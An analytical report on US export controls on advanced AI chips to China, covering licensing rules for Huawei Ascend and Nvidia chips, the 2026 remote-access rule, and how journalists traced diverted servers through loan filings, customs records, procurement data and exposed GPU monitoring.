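A cloud company that replaces its H800s from summer 2023 with 910Cs is giving up chips that US rules allow it to run for ones that BIS presumes it may not run. It could have good commercial reasons for the change, but as a Huawei customer it is very unlikely to obtain the two authorisations that BIS asks for. Refusing the 910Cs because of the US guidance could also get it into trouble under Chinese law.

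The cloud company's foreign suppliers and lenders face most of the pressure, because they have to decide whether selling it a network switch or updating its software amounts to servicing an Ascend chip. A sensible company would keep separate inventories so that a foreign supplier could show which machines its products went into. For other Chinese brands, the first step is to calculate the chip's total processing performance and performance density, as for an Nvidia chip, because the guidance does not cover accelerators below the limits.

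### Finding out where the parts came from

According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, Huawei also makes the 910C at SMIC, so the model name does not identify the foundry. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stockpile to last through 2025, and Huawei reportedly aimed to build about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 1.2 million dies. A 910C from late 2026 is therefore more likely to contain SMIC dies than one from early 2025. The date on the package is only weak evidence, though, because it shows when the chip was assembled, and the die inside may be two years older.

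Only a teardown can establish who made the parts in an accelerator. Each foundry's process leaves characteristic structures in the silicon, which specialists can see under an electron microscope and use to recognise Chinese as well as foreign production. For example, TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* mentions a Huawei phone chip that the firm traced to SMIC's N+3 process. The assessor should examine both dies of a 910C and identify the memory separately, because a SMIC die can be packaged with Korean HBM.

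| What the teardown finds | What follows under US rules |
|---|---|
| A TSMC die in a 910B or 910C | Diverted, since Huawei needed a licence and TSMC says it did not supply the company |
| A SMIC die and Korean memory in a Huawei chip | The memory was probably diverted, and BIS's presumption applies to the die |
| A Chinese die and Chinese memory in a Huawei chip | No foreign part to trace, so the case rests on BIS's presumption about licences and machinery |
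| A TSMC die in another Chinese company's chip | Possibly lawful, depending on its performance, the date and the designer |

The first Ascend 910, launched in 2019, is an exception because TSMC could lawfully make dies for it until September 2020. Finding a TSMC die in one is therefore not evidence of diversion.

Testing destroys the chip, so an assessor can open only a few. If a fifth of a large fleet of 910Cs contained TSMC dies, a random sample of five chips would include none of the affected ones about a third of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take a sample of 14, and even that may reveal very little if the operator chooses the chips.

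## Chips that Chinese cloud companies own or rent outside mainland China

A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips at home can use chips in another country. Location alone does not reliably show the legal status of those chips, because who owns and uses a chip can trigger a licence requirement even in a country where other buyers could get the same chip without a licence. Since November 2026, a change of user can also trigger the requirement after delivery, even if the chip has not moved.

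### Owning, leasing and renting

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou wants to use 1,000 H200s in Johor, Malaysia. It can set up a Malaysian subsidiary that buys the servers. It can sign a three-year lease with a Malaysian operator, which buys the servers and reserves them for the company. Or it can rent computing power by the hour from a cloud service and share the machines with other customers.

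Engineers in Hangzhou would log in much the same way whether their company owns the chips through a subsidiary, leases them or rents them by the hour, but the paperwork differs. If a subsidiary owns the chips, its name is on the export documents, and anyone can look up its parent. If the company leases them, the Malaysian operator is the buyer on every shipping record, and the Chinese tenant appears only in the contract. Hourly rental may leave only account and usage records. A news report that a Chinese company "has" 1,000 chips in Malaysia could describe any of these arrangements.

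US export restrictions on China also cover Hong Kong, so they still apply to the H200s waiting there. Morrison Foerster notes that a company headquartered in Hong Kong counts as Chinese wherever it operates. The rules list Macau separately but treat it in much the same way.

### The headquarters rule

On 17 November 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters now needed a licence to send these chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one, wherever the company itself was located. Country Group D:5 is the list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

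The earlier limits depended mainly on where the chips were going, and neither Singapore nor Malaysia was a restricted destination. An H100 that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary received in June 2023 can therefore be there lawfully without a licence, though the same chip would have needed one to be shipped to Shenzhen.

The headquarters requirement became harder to interpret in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from its old section of the EAR to the section containing the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters then asked whether the headquarters requirement still applied.

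When BIS announced in 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, some lawyers thought the existing controls on companies with a parent in China still applied. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) pointed out that BIS had announced no change to them. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that BIS's notice that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

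On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement still applied, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, and that the promise not to enforce covered only chips for other companies. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers servers containing the chips.

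Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the controls. It puts the possible gap at 18 months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the non-enforcement notice and the guidance. By BIS's account, a supplier that sold a Blackwell server to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in September 2025 without a licence exported it unlawfully. The exporter's confusion would matter more for prosecution than for tracing the chip.

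The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres go on using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), interpreted this as including data centres that may have received chips without the required licence. BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The permission does not make the original export lawful, and it applies only to duties that might arise "because of this guidance", so an operator that knows its servers were smuggled cannot safely rely on it.

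### The limit of 12 million

Neither the headquarters rule nor the May guidance mentioned Chinese companies that rent chips. BIS addressed this with an interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

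A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". This is the combined TPP of the chips concerned. For H200s, at 15,832 each, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer these customers up to 757 H200s and stay under the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the equivalent numbers for several other chips, and the same division gives the figure for the A100.

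| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

H20s do not count, because the rule covers only chips in the control class above theirs.

The limit is low for AI training. DeepSeek's two-month V3 run would have taken about five months on 757 chips of the same speed. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the limit.

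Chips in separate buildings count together if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The links can be physical or digital. An operator with 500 H200s for Chinese customers in Johor and 400 in Singapore is over the limit if it runs the two sites as one system. The wording also appears to add customers together, so ten Chinese companies with 80 H200s each would together exceed the limit. It is less clear how to count a customer who rents 1,000 chips for one afternoon.

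The rule also covers access for a customer from outside China that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Japanese start-up with no Chinese shareholders could therefore count towards the limit if it did such work.

An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. It could matter a good deal to Chinese shopping and video companies, but it is narrow. A cluster that ranks videos and also trains a chatbot would not qualify.

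National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H200s in Virginia without triggering the rule.

### Changes of use and the 90 days

BIS treats a switch from permitted to restricted use as an in-country transfer. For example, an operator in Bangkok that lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for Thai and Japanese customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in December 2026, even if it bought the servers second-hand.

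The requirements took effect immediately, but data centres that were already providing restricted access before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A service above the limit that began on 1 December 2026 gets no such period. Some press reports have mistaken the end of the 90 days for the date on which the rule begins. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, for example, stated that the requirements would take effect in 90 days. Goods already on their way had a separate allowance of 30 days.

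It is unclear what happens to an operator that misses the February deadline. BIS warns only of "future export restrictions", and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would exempt operators from. An operator that continues without a licence may be unable to buy more chips, but it is not clear that the chips it already has would become unlawful.

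### What suppliers must record

A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a restricted use must now obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks should cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

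The checks cover more companies than the limit, which depends on where a company is headquartered. A Singapore start-up with a large Chinese shareholder should appear in the supplier's files but may not count towards the 12 million limit. Jones Day describes companies under Chinese ownership or control as covered customers, a broader reading than the other law firms give.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted use needs permission, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). An operator that has received this warning would find it hard to claim ignorance. Shipments made before the rule have no equivalent records.

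### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion. This applies whoever will use the chips. An H200 that reaches Johor in December 2026 needs a licence even if every customer is Malaysian, though one that arrived a month earlier for the same customers did not.

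Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Greenberg Traurig's summary of the reports does not mention serial numbers, so BIS could use them to check totals but probably not to trace an individual chip. Exempt American operators are still subject to the limit on Chinese customers.

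### Whether renting already needed a licence

In the November rule, BIS also claimed that some of this access had needed a licence since 2023. The headquarters rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now reads this to include chips sent to another country so that a Chinese company can use them remotely. BIS applies this reading where the Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power. It says that companies should voluntarily disclose violations.

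This older requirement, as BIS interprets it, and the new limit can give opposite results. A data centre with 400 H200s, all leased to one Chinese tenant, is below 12 million TPP but above 50%. Another, with 10,000 H200s, rents 1,000 of them to Chinese customers and is well over 12 million TPP but far below 50%.

Several law firms doubt that the 2023 rule meant what BIS now says. National Law Review points out that the text did not expressly extend "for an entity" to the delivery of computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), cites a contrary BIS advisory opinion from January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. Wiley concludes that data centres were free to offer remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border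 Crossing* (2026) says only that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent it.

BIS's actions in 2025 are also hard to reconcile with its claim. In May of that year it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. The warning would have been largely redundant if many of those shipments already needed a licence. That month, National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* (2025) said that no US export control would restrict cloud computing rentals once the Diffusion Rule was gone. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule.

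BIS can reasonably reply that the advisory opinions concerned the cloud provider's service, whereas the 2023 rule concerned the export of the chip. For example, a distributor that shipped 1,000 H100s to Johor in 2024, knowing that one Chinese tenant had reserved the whole building, would have come close to exporting them for that tenant. BIS's argument is much weaker if the tenant arrived a year later, because the chips were not meant for it when they were exported. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair if the tenant had already reserved the building and rather generous to BIS if it arrived later.

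The table shows when a shipment of H100s to a Malaysian data centre needed a US licence.

| Chinese company's position | Before 17 Nov 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 to 18 Nov 2026 | From 19 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the chips through a subsidiary | Ordinarily no | Yes | Yes |
| Leases most of the data centre | Ordinarily no | Disputed | Yes |
| Rents a minority share | Ordinarily no | Ordinarily no | Yes, unless the operator is American and the Chinese share is within the limit |

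For a disputed lease, an assessor should record the delivery date, the tenant's share of the computing power and what the seller knew at the time. More documents would not settle the chips' licence status, because the disagreement is about the law. The same legal doubt applies to the Blackwell chips that DeepSeek may have rented abroad, if it was the main user of the data centre.

### Chips already installed

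A chip that was lawfully in a foreign data centre on 18 November 2026 can lawfully stay there with the same permitted users. An operator has to act if it already serves Chinese customers above the limit or wants to start. A Chinese company's subsidiary may also have to act, even if its H100s arrived before the headquarters rule, because supplying its parent in Hangzhou also counts as providing access to a Chinese company.

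The remote-access limit probably changes very little inside mainland China, and legacy, licensed and smuggled chips there keep the status they had. BIS presented the rule as a measure about third countries, but the text covers data centres at "any destination worldwide". Read literally, the 90-day deadline could apply to a Hangzhou data centre with 2023 H800s and only Chinese customers. That would undo the legacy status of most of the older stock in China, and BIS would surely have announced it if it had intended that.

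## Tracing chips through contracts, customs records and loan filings

Journalists and researchers can't ask data centres who their customers are, as suppliers can, or ask suppliers for their sales records, as BIS can. They work instead from records that Chinese companies and public bodies had to file for other reasons. Each kind of record covers a different stage in a chip's history, and it is easy to mistake an early stage for a later one. For example, a record may show that a university requested eight H100s, but the university may never have received them.

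| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A buyer wanted goods of this description | Whether anyone supplied them |
| Contract award | A supplier agreed to deliver at a price | Whether it did, and with which chips |
| Customs record | Goods with this description and value crossed a border on a given date | What the crates contained and where they went next |
| Loan or lease filing | A lender accepted particular machines as security | How and when they entered China |
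| Company register | Who owns and runs a company, and since when | What the company has bought |

None of these proves that a chip is running, although a loan filing that gives a site and a serial number comes close.

### Plans, tenders and awards

In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for data centres in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, that would use about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, but by June 2025 Bloomberg could confirm only seven that were under construction or had secured tenders for computing services. US officials thought that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. They may have missed many, but the 115,000 figure counts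 chips the projects planned to use, so adding it to an estimate of China's stock would include chips that nobody had shown to be there.

An award is better evidence because a named supplier has committed to a price, but it can be vague about the goods. In June 2026 the Chinese government's procurement website announced that a Tianjin company would supply an "RTX5090" and a "DGXSPark" (a graphics card and a desktop AI computer) to a supercomputing centre in Jinan. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the notice gave the quantity as "one batch" and the brand as Yixin, the reseller's own. It was also unclear whether the card was the ordinary RTX 5090, which needs a licence for China, or a version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

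The contract was worth 148,500 yuan, or about $22,000, so the batch was probably a few machines. The version of the card matters less than usual because the centre has been on the Entity List since 2021, so a supplier would need a licence to sell it either version.

A contract award doesn't show that the chips were delivered. In 2022 Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an Nvidia partner, won a 780,000 yuan contract to supply accelerators to a Chinese military cyber unit. The Wire China reports that the records do not show whether Sitonholy fulfilled it. The US Commerce Department sanctioned the company in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the military, which makes delivery more likely but doesn't confirm it for this contract.

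### The GB300 rack in Shanghai

Bloomberg traced a single machine much further in an investigation published on 27 November 2026, which also ran in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The investigation started with a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank to Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at a large Shanghai data-centre site called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shuoyao had offered computing equipment as collateral, and the bank's filing that month included a serial number.

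Since January 2021, China's central bank has run a national register of claims on equipment and other movable property. It covers equipment mortgages, finance leases and sales in which the seller keeps title to the goods, according to the People's Bank of China's *Measures for the Unified Registration of Movable Property and Rights Guarantees* (2021). The public can search it, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2021). The bank does not check entries, and whoever registers a claim is responsible for its accuracy, according to the People's Bank of China's *China to Implement Unified Registration for Pledge of Movable Property and Rights*. Lenders still have a good reason to identify the machines precisely, because a vague description would make their claims harder to enforce.

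Bloomberg entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers. The listed model name matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Bloomberg then sent Gigabyte the serial number and asked who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy.

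Three days later, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said the company had traced the servers' serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer. It said the servers did not belong in Shanghai and that it could not explain their move there.

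The serial number is genuine, it belongs to a GB300 rack, and Gigabyte shipped that rack to Malaysia. The model name is especially good evidence because it came from the warranty database, not from a borrower who might have exaggerated. If the filing is accurate, the rack entered China between late 2025 and November 2026. No licence to export Blackwell chips to China is publicly known, so if the rack is in Shanghai, it was diverted.

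The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai comes from the filing. A bank would normally want to see a rack before lending against it, but Bloomberg mentions no inspection or photograph. The evidence also doesn't show who moved the rack out of Malaysia, whether Gigabyte's customer knew about it, or what Shanghai Shuoyao was told when it bought the rack. Gigabyte's sale may well have been lawful, because in late 2025 a supplier ordinarily needed no licence to ship to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed, one of Shuoyao's business partners, had diverted hardware to the site.

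### Other servers in the loan filings

Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg had found 193 servers that a unit of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing pledged in January 2025, declared to be worth 485 million yuan ($73 million). Nairametrics' *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026) breaks them down by maker. The servers do not all have the same status under US rules.

| Servers | Chips | Finding on this evidence |
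|---|---|---|
| 22 from Dell | H800 | Unresolved, because the date of entry is unknown |
| 52 from Super Micro | H100 or H200 | Almost certainly diverted, because neither was ever free to ship to China and no licence is known from that time |
| 119 from Gigabyte | Not identified | Unresolved |

Bloomberg checked the serial numbers of the Dell servers with a source familiar with their sale to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia could have bought the full-speed H100, so its choice of the H800, the slower variant made for China, suggests that someone meant the servers for China from the start. Sending them there would have been lawful before the cut-off in late 2023. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

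Judging by the declared values, the 119 Gigabyte machines probably contained AI chips. Even if the other 74 servers were worth $450,000 each, the highest price in a similar filing, the Gigabyte machines would average about $334,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. But the price doesn't show whether the chips were lawful H800s or smuggled H100s, and a borrower has a motive to overstate the value of its collateral.

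Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, also founded Shanghai Longteng, according to press reports. Company records show that she gave up her shares in 2017, and Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* reports that Huang Yu, identified as her sister, took over as majority owner. The records are good evidence of a family connection, but they don't show that Alice Huang bought these servers.

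A New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), used serial numbers on a larger scale. Reporters read hundreds of pages of central-bank filings, in which Nvidia's name does not appear and the goods are described as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". They looked up the serial numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte and identified nearly 400 servers at three companies. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips.

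DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* reports that warranties for most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, according to Gigabyte's records. The first licensed H200s reached China in the summer of 2026, so although warranty and arrival dates can differ, these dates cast serious doubt on any claim that the H200s were licensed. The dates of the loan filings can be stronger evidence, because many filings predate President Trump's December 2025 announcement of H200 sales, and a server that was already collateral in China cannot have arrived under a later licence.

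### A shipment of "storage chassis"

In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the Yangtze River Delta site, received an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai's Pudong airport. Bloomberg found the shipment in records compiled by Big Trade Data. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housings for storage servers, but gave them product code 847150, the code for computing servers. The unit price was $264,108, which is far too much for a housing and within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips.

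The description, code and price in the document do not match, but the shipment's contents can only be inferred. Dividing the $11 million value by the unit price gives about 42 units, or 40 to 43 if the value was rounded to the nearest million. If every unit was a server with eight GPUs, the shipment contained about 336 chips, though no published record gives that number.

An assessor doesn't need to know the exact model in this case, because in May 2025 every Hopper chip, including the H20, needed a licence for China, and BIS had not yet begun to license H20s. If the servers contained any Hopper chips, they were almost certainly diverted. A lawful explanation would require very expensive servers without restricted accelerators. Such servers exist, but it would be odd to declare them as storage chassis.

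Kezhan later disclosed 32 servers with H200s at the Shanghai site. These may have been most of the 42, but the loan documents gave only model names with a Gigabyte prefix and no serial numbers, so only the company and the rough quantity connect the two records. Kezhan's filings also describe a GB200 server, which uses Blackwell chips.

Some exporters are much less careful to hide what they ship. In February and March 2025 a Malaysian logistics firm sent two consignments labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", according to the open-source research group All Eyes on Wagner (2025). The second label is wrong because the H100 is not a GeForce gaming card, but it is still more informative than "storage chassis", and a search for chip names would find it.

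### The C4ADS and WireScreen studies

Two organisations published larger studies in 2026. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, had helped The New York Times in 2024 by searching more than 100,000 procurement documents. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers a much shorter period, and a longer report, C4ADS (2026), adds trade records. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied military and government purchases and summarised its findings in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.

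| | C4ADS, contracts | C4ADS, trade | WireScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 2019 to 2025 |
| Buyers or route | Chinese universities and research institutions | Through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | Chinese military and government |
| Records | Procurement contracts | 50 export shipments | More than 3,800, of which over 540 name an accelerator |
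| Main count | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million | About $13.4 million of restricted GPUs | A100 in 177 records, A800 in 70, H100 in 58, H800 in 17 |

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A search for chip names would have missed Kezhan's single $11 million shipment, which was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments in C4ADS's three-year count.

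Most of the 56 chips came as part of larger orders, through resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. C4ADS marks whether each of its examples was an award or only a tender. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s, while Shanghai Maritime University had only invited bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s. Another example is a contract for a "facial recognition server" with no chip named, which gives some indication of the buyer's plans but can't be added to a count of restricted chips.

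The title of WireScreen's report is stronger than procurement records can support. *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (The New York Times, 2026) points out that the records show suppliers agreed to deliver the chips but do not document final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. He is probably right that some chips arrived, since it would be surprising if several hundred contracts had all fallen through, but the records don't show how many.

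In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, are more cautious about similar documents. They found hundreds of Chinese military requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one laboratory's request for 16 H100s in May 2025, but say they can't assess the scale of the military's use of US chips from these documents.

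The two studies also treat older models differently. WireScreen's period begins before the controls and its summary gives one total for each model, so it is unclear how many of the 177 A100 records came after August 2022. WireScreen says the 70 A800 records date from the year or so when the chip could be sold legally, which makes them weak evidence of smuggling. But a chip's age doesn't exempt a buyer on the Entity List. WireScreen's largest contract, for a 474-node cluster worth about $55 million, came from the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the list since 2015. The summary doesn't name the cluster's chips, but at about $116,000 each, the nodes are unlikely to be eight-H100 servers.

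C4ADS avoids the problem of dates because all its contracts are recent. It counts A100s as restricted chips because the controls have covered the model since October 2022, but four A100s sold in 2025 could have been in a Chinese warehouse since 2021. When Reuters found ten Chinese institutions buying Nvidia chips inside servers from Dell, Super Micro and Gigabyte in 2024, Nvidia said the tenders specified products that had been exported before the restrictions. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers were using up old stock, according to Thubron, in *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*.

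If the four chips came from old stock, they weren't smuggled into China, but selling them there still needed a US licence, so they were probably diverted either way. Because A100s could be old stock, contracts for them don't establish C4ADS's broader claim that restricted chips "continue to reach China". Contracts for newer models are better evidence. A second WireScreen study found that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. If the suppliers delivered, those chips were almost certainly smuggled at some point, because no H100 was ever free to enter China.

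### How counts go wrong

Specifications are often inflated or garbled. *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 lease found by Reuters for 128 servers with eight GPUs each and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". At the H100's 989.5 teraflops each, the 1,024 chips would reach 1,013 petaflops, so whoever wrote the filing probably multiplied by 1,000 or copied the figure for one chip and changed the unit. The number still suggests Hopper-generation chips, but the H800 has the same speed as the H100, so it can't show whether the chips were restricted when they entered China. Reuters said the records did not establish this.

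Purchasing offices may also copy text. A college that reuses a 2021 specification could ask for A100s in 2025 without checking whether they are on sale. Tenders that share the same wording and mistakes probably come from one template, so they are poor evidence of separate decisions to buy that model.

Chinese dealers resell servers to one another, so the same machine can appear in several contracts. The 28 Blackwell servers that The New York Times identified belong to Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, which bought them for nearly $15 million from a Chinese supplier, Yixing Zhihui. If Yixing Zhihui had bought them from another dealer, an analyst who added up the contracts would count 56 servers. Failed purchases can also be counted twice, since a Chinese military computing institute relisted some of its failed tenders in another form.

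Loan filings are especially prone to double counting because a company can refinance equipment it already has. Reuters counted up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million and warned that the sums did not necessarily represent distinct purchases. One lease covered 128 servers at up to $450,000 each, or up to $57.6 million in total. Another, from an arm of the state aviation group AVIC, covered 128 servers worth $57 million. Comparing serial numbers would show whether these were two orders for the same product or one set of machines financed twice.

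Reuters counted 764 machines, The New York Times nearly 400 and Bloomberg 193, but these totals probably overlap too. Reuters and the Times, for example, both examined filings by Wuhu Century Longteng.

Other errors make the totals too low. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, according to WireScreen, so the purchase can look like an order for a Chinese machine. Customers can also buy computing time without buying any chips, as the military's logistics force did when it awarded a 20 million yuan contract for GPU hours to Paratera, a commercial computing company. Official notices sometimes conceal the buyer's name. In an analysis of Nvidia's Chinese partners, The Wire China counted such contracts together with those of buyers on the Entity List because concealment usually points to a sensitive state body. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can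 check an unnamed buyer against the list.

Records also disappear or change. Nvidia removed Aperia from its public list of cloud partners after the arrest of Aperia's chief executive in 2025, and removed Century Litong from its partner list in November 2026. The current lists don't show that both companies once had Nvidia's approval, which bears on how they could have obtained chips. Borrowers and lenders can also amend or cancel entries in the collateral register. An investigator should therefore save a dated copy of each page, as Radio Free Asia did with the Jinan notice, and of each warranty lookup, because a manufacturer can close its database to the public at any time.

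## Evidence from the hardware itself

Bloomberg could trace the GB300 rack in Shanghai because a bank had recorded its serial number. Every working chip also stores identifying details, which someone with access to the machine, or sometimes just to its network, can read without any paperwork. Enforcement agencies have made little use of this so far. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips, reviews recent US smuggling cases and finds that investigators reconstructed each one from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

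### Reading a chip's identity

An engineer logged in to a server can list each Nvidia chip's model, serial number, unique device identifier and firmware version in a few seconds. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls the chip.) These details are better evidence than a sticker, since relabelling an H100 doesn't change the model name stored inside it. They are not conclusive, because whoever controls the machine also controls the software that displays them.

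None of these details records a sale or a licence. The factory sets the serial number before anyone knows where the chip will end up, and nothing in the chip changes when BIS approves an export or a broker resells the server. A recent firmware version shows only that someone has updated the chip, which an owner who bought it lawfully in 2021 could do as easily as someone who bought a smuggled one.

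To establish a chip's legal status, an assessor has to match its serial number with the maker's shipping register. For an A100 in Hangzhou, the register might show delivery to a Shanghai distributor in March 2021, which would strongly support a claim that the chip was exported before the controls took effect. Delivery to a Singapore cloud company in 2023 would raise serious doubts about whether the chip reached China legally.

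No single register tracks a chip through every sale. Nvidia knows which server maker received a chip, the server maker knows who bought the finished machine, and a distributor may know the next buyer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners, though they accept that covering resales abroad would need cooperation that some foreign governments may not give. The laboratory test before export would be a convenient time to register licensed H200s.

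### The 32 B300s on China Telecom's network

On 22 October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava announced that it had found 32 Nvidia B300s at internet addresses that location databases place in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava's post did not name the network's owner, which The Information identified as the state-owned carrier China Telecom (Liu, *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*).

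Many operators run an Nvidia program called DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's temperature, workload and similar readings for other monitoring software to collect. Operators should keep those readings on an internal network, but some had left them open to the internet, along with each chip's exact model name and unique identifier, so Lava needed no password to see them.

The 32 B300s would fill four ordinary eight-GPU servers. Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at Chinese addresses in all, including 1,156 RTX 4090s, 160 RTX 4090 Ds and 374 Blackwell chips. About 86% of the Blackwell chips were in eight-GPU machines, or roughly 40 servers. Nvidia's RTX 50 gaming cards also use the Blackwell design, so the 374 may not all be data-centre chips. The figures can't be used to estimate a national total, because Lava could see only the operators who had left their monitoring open.

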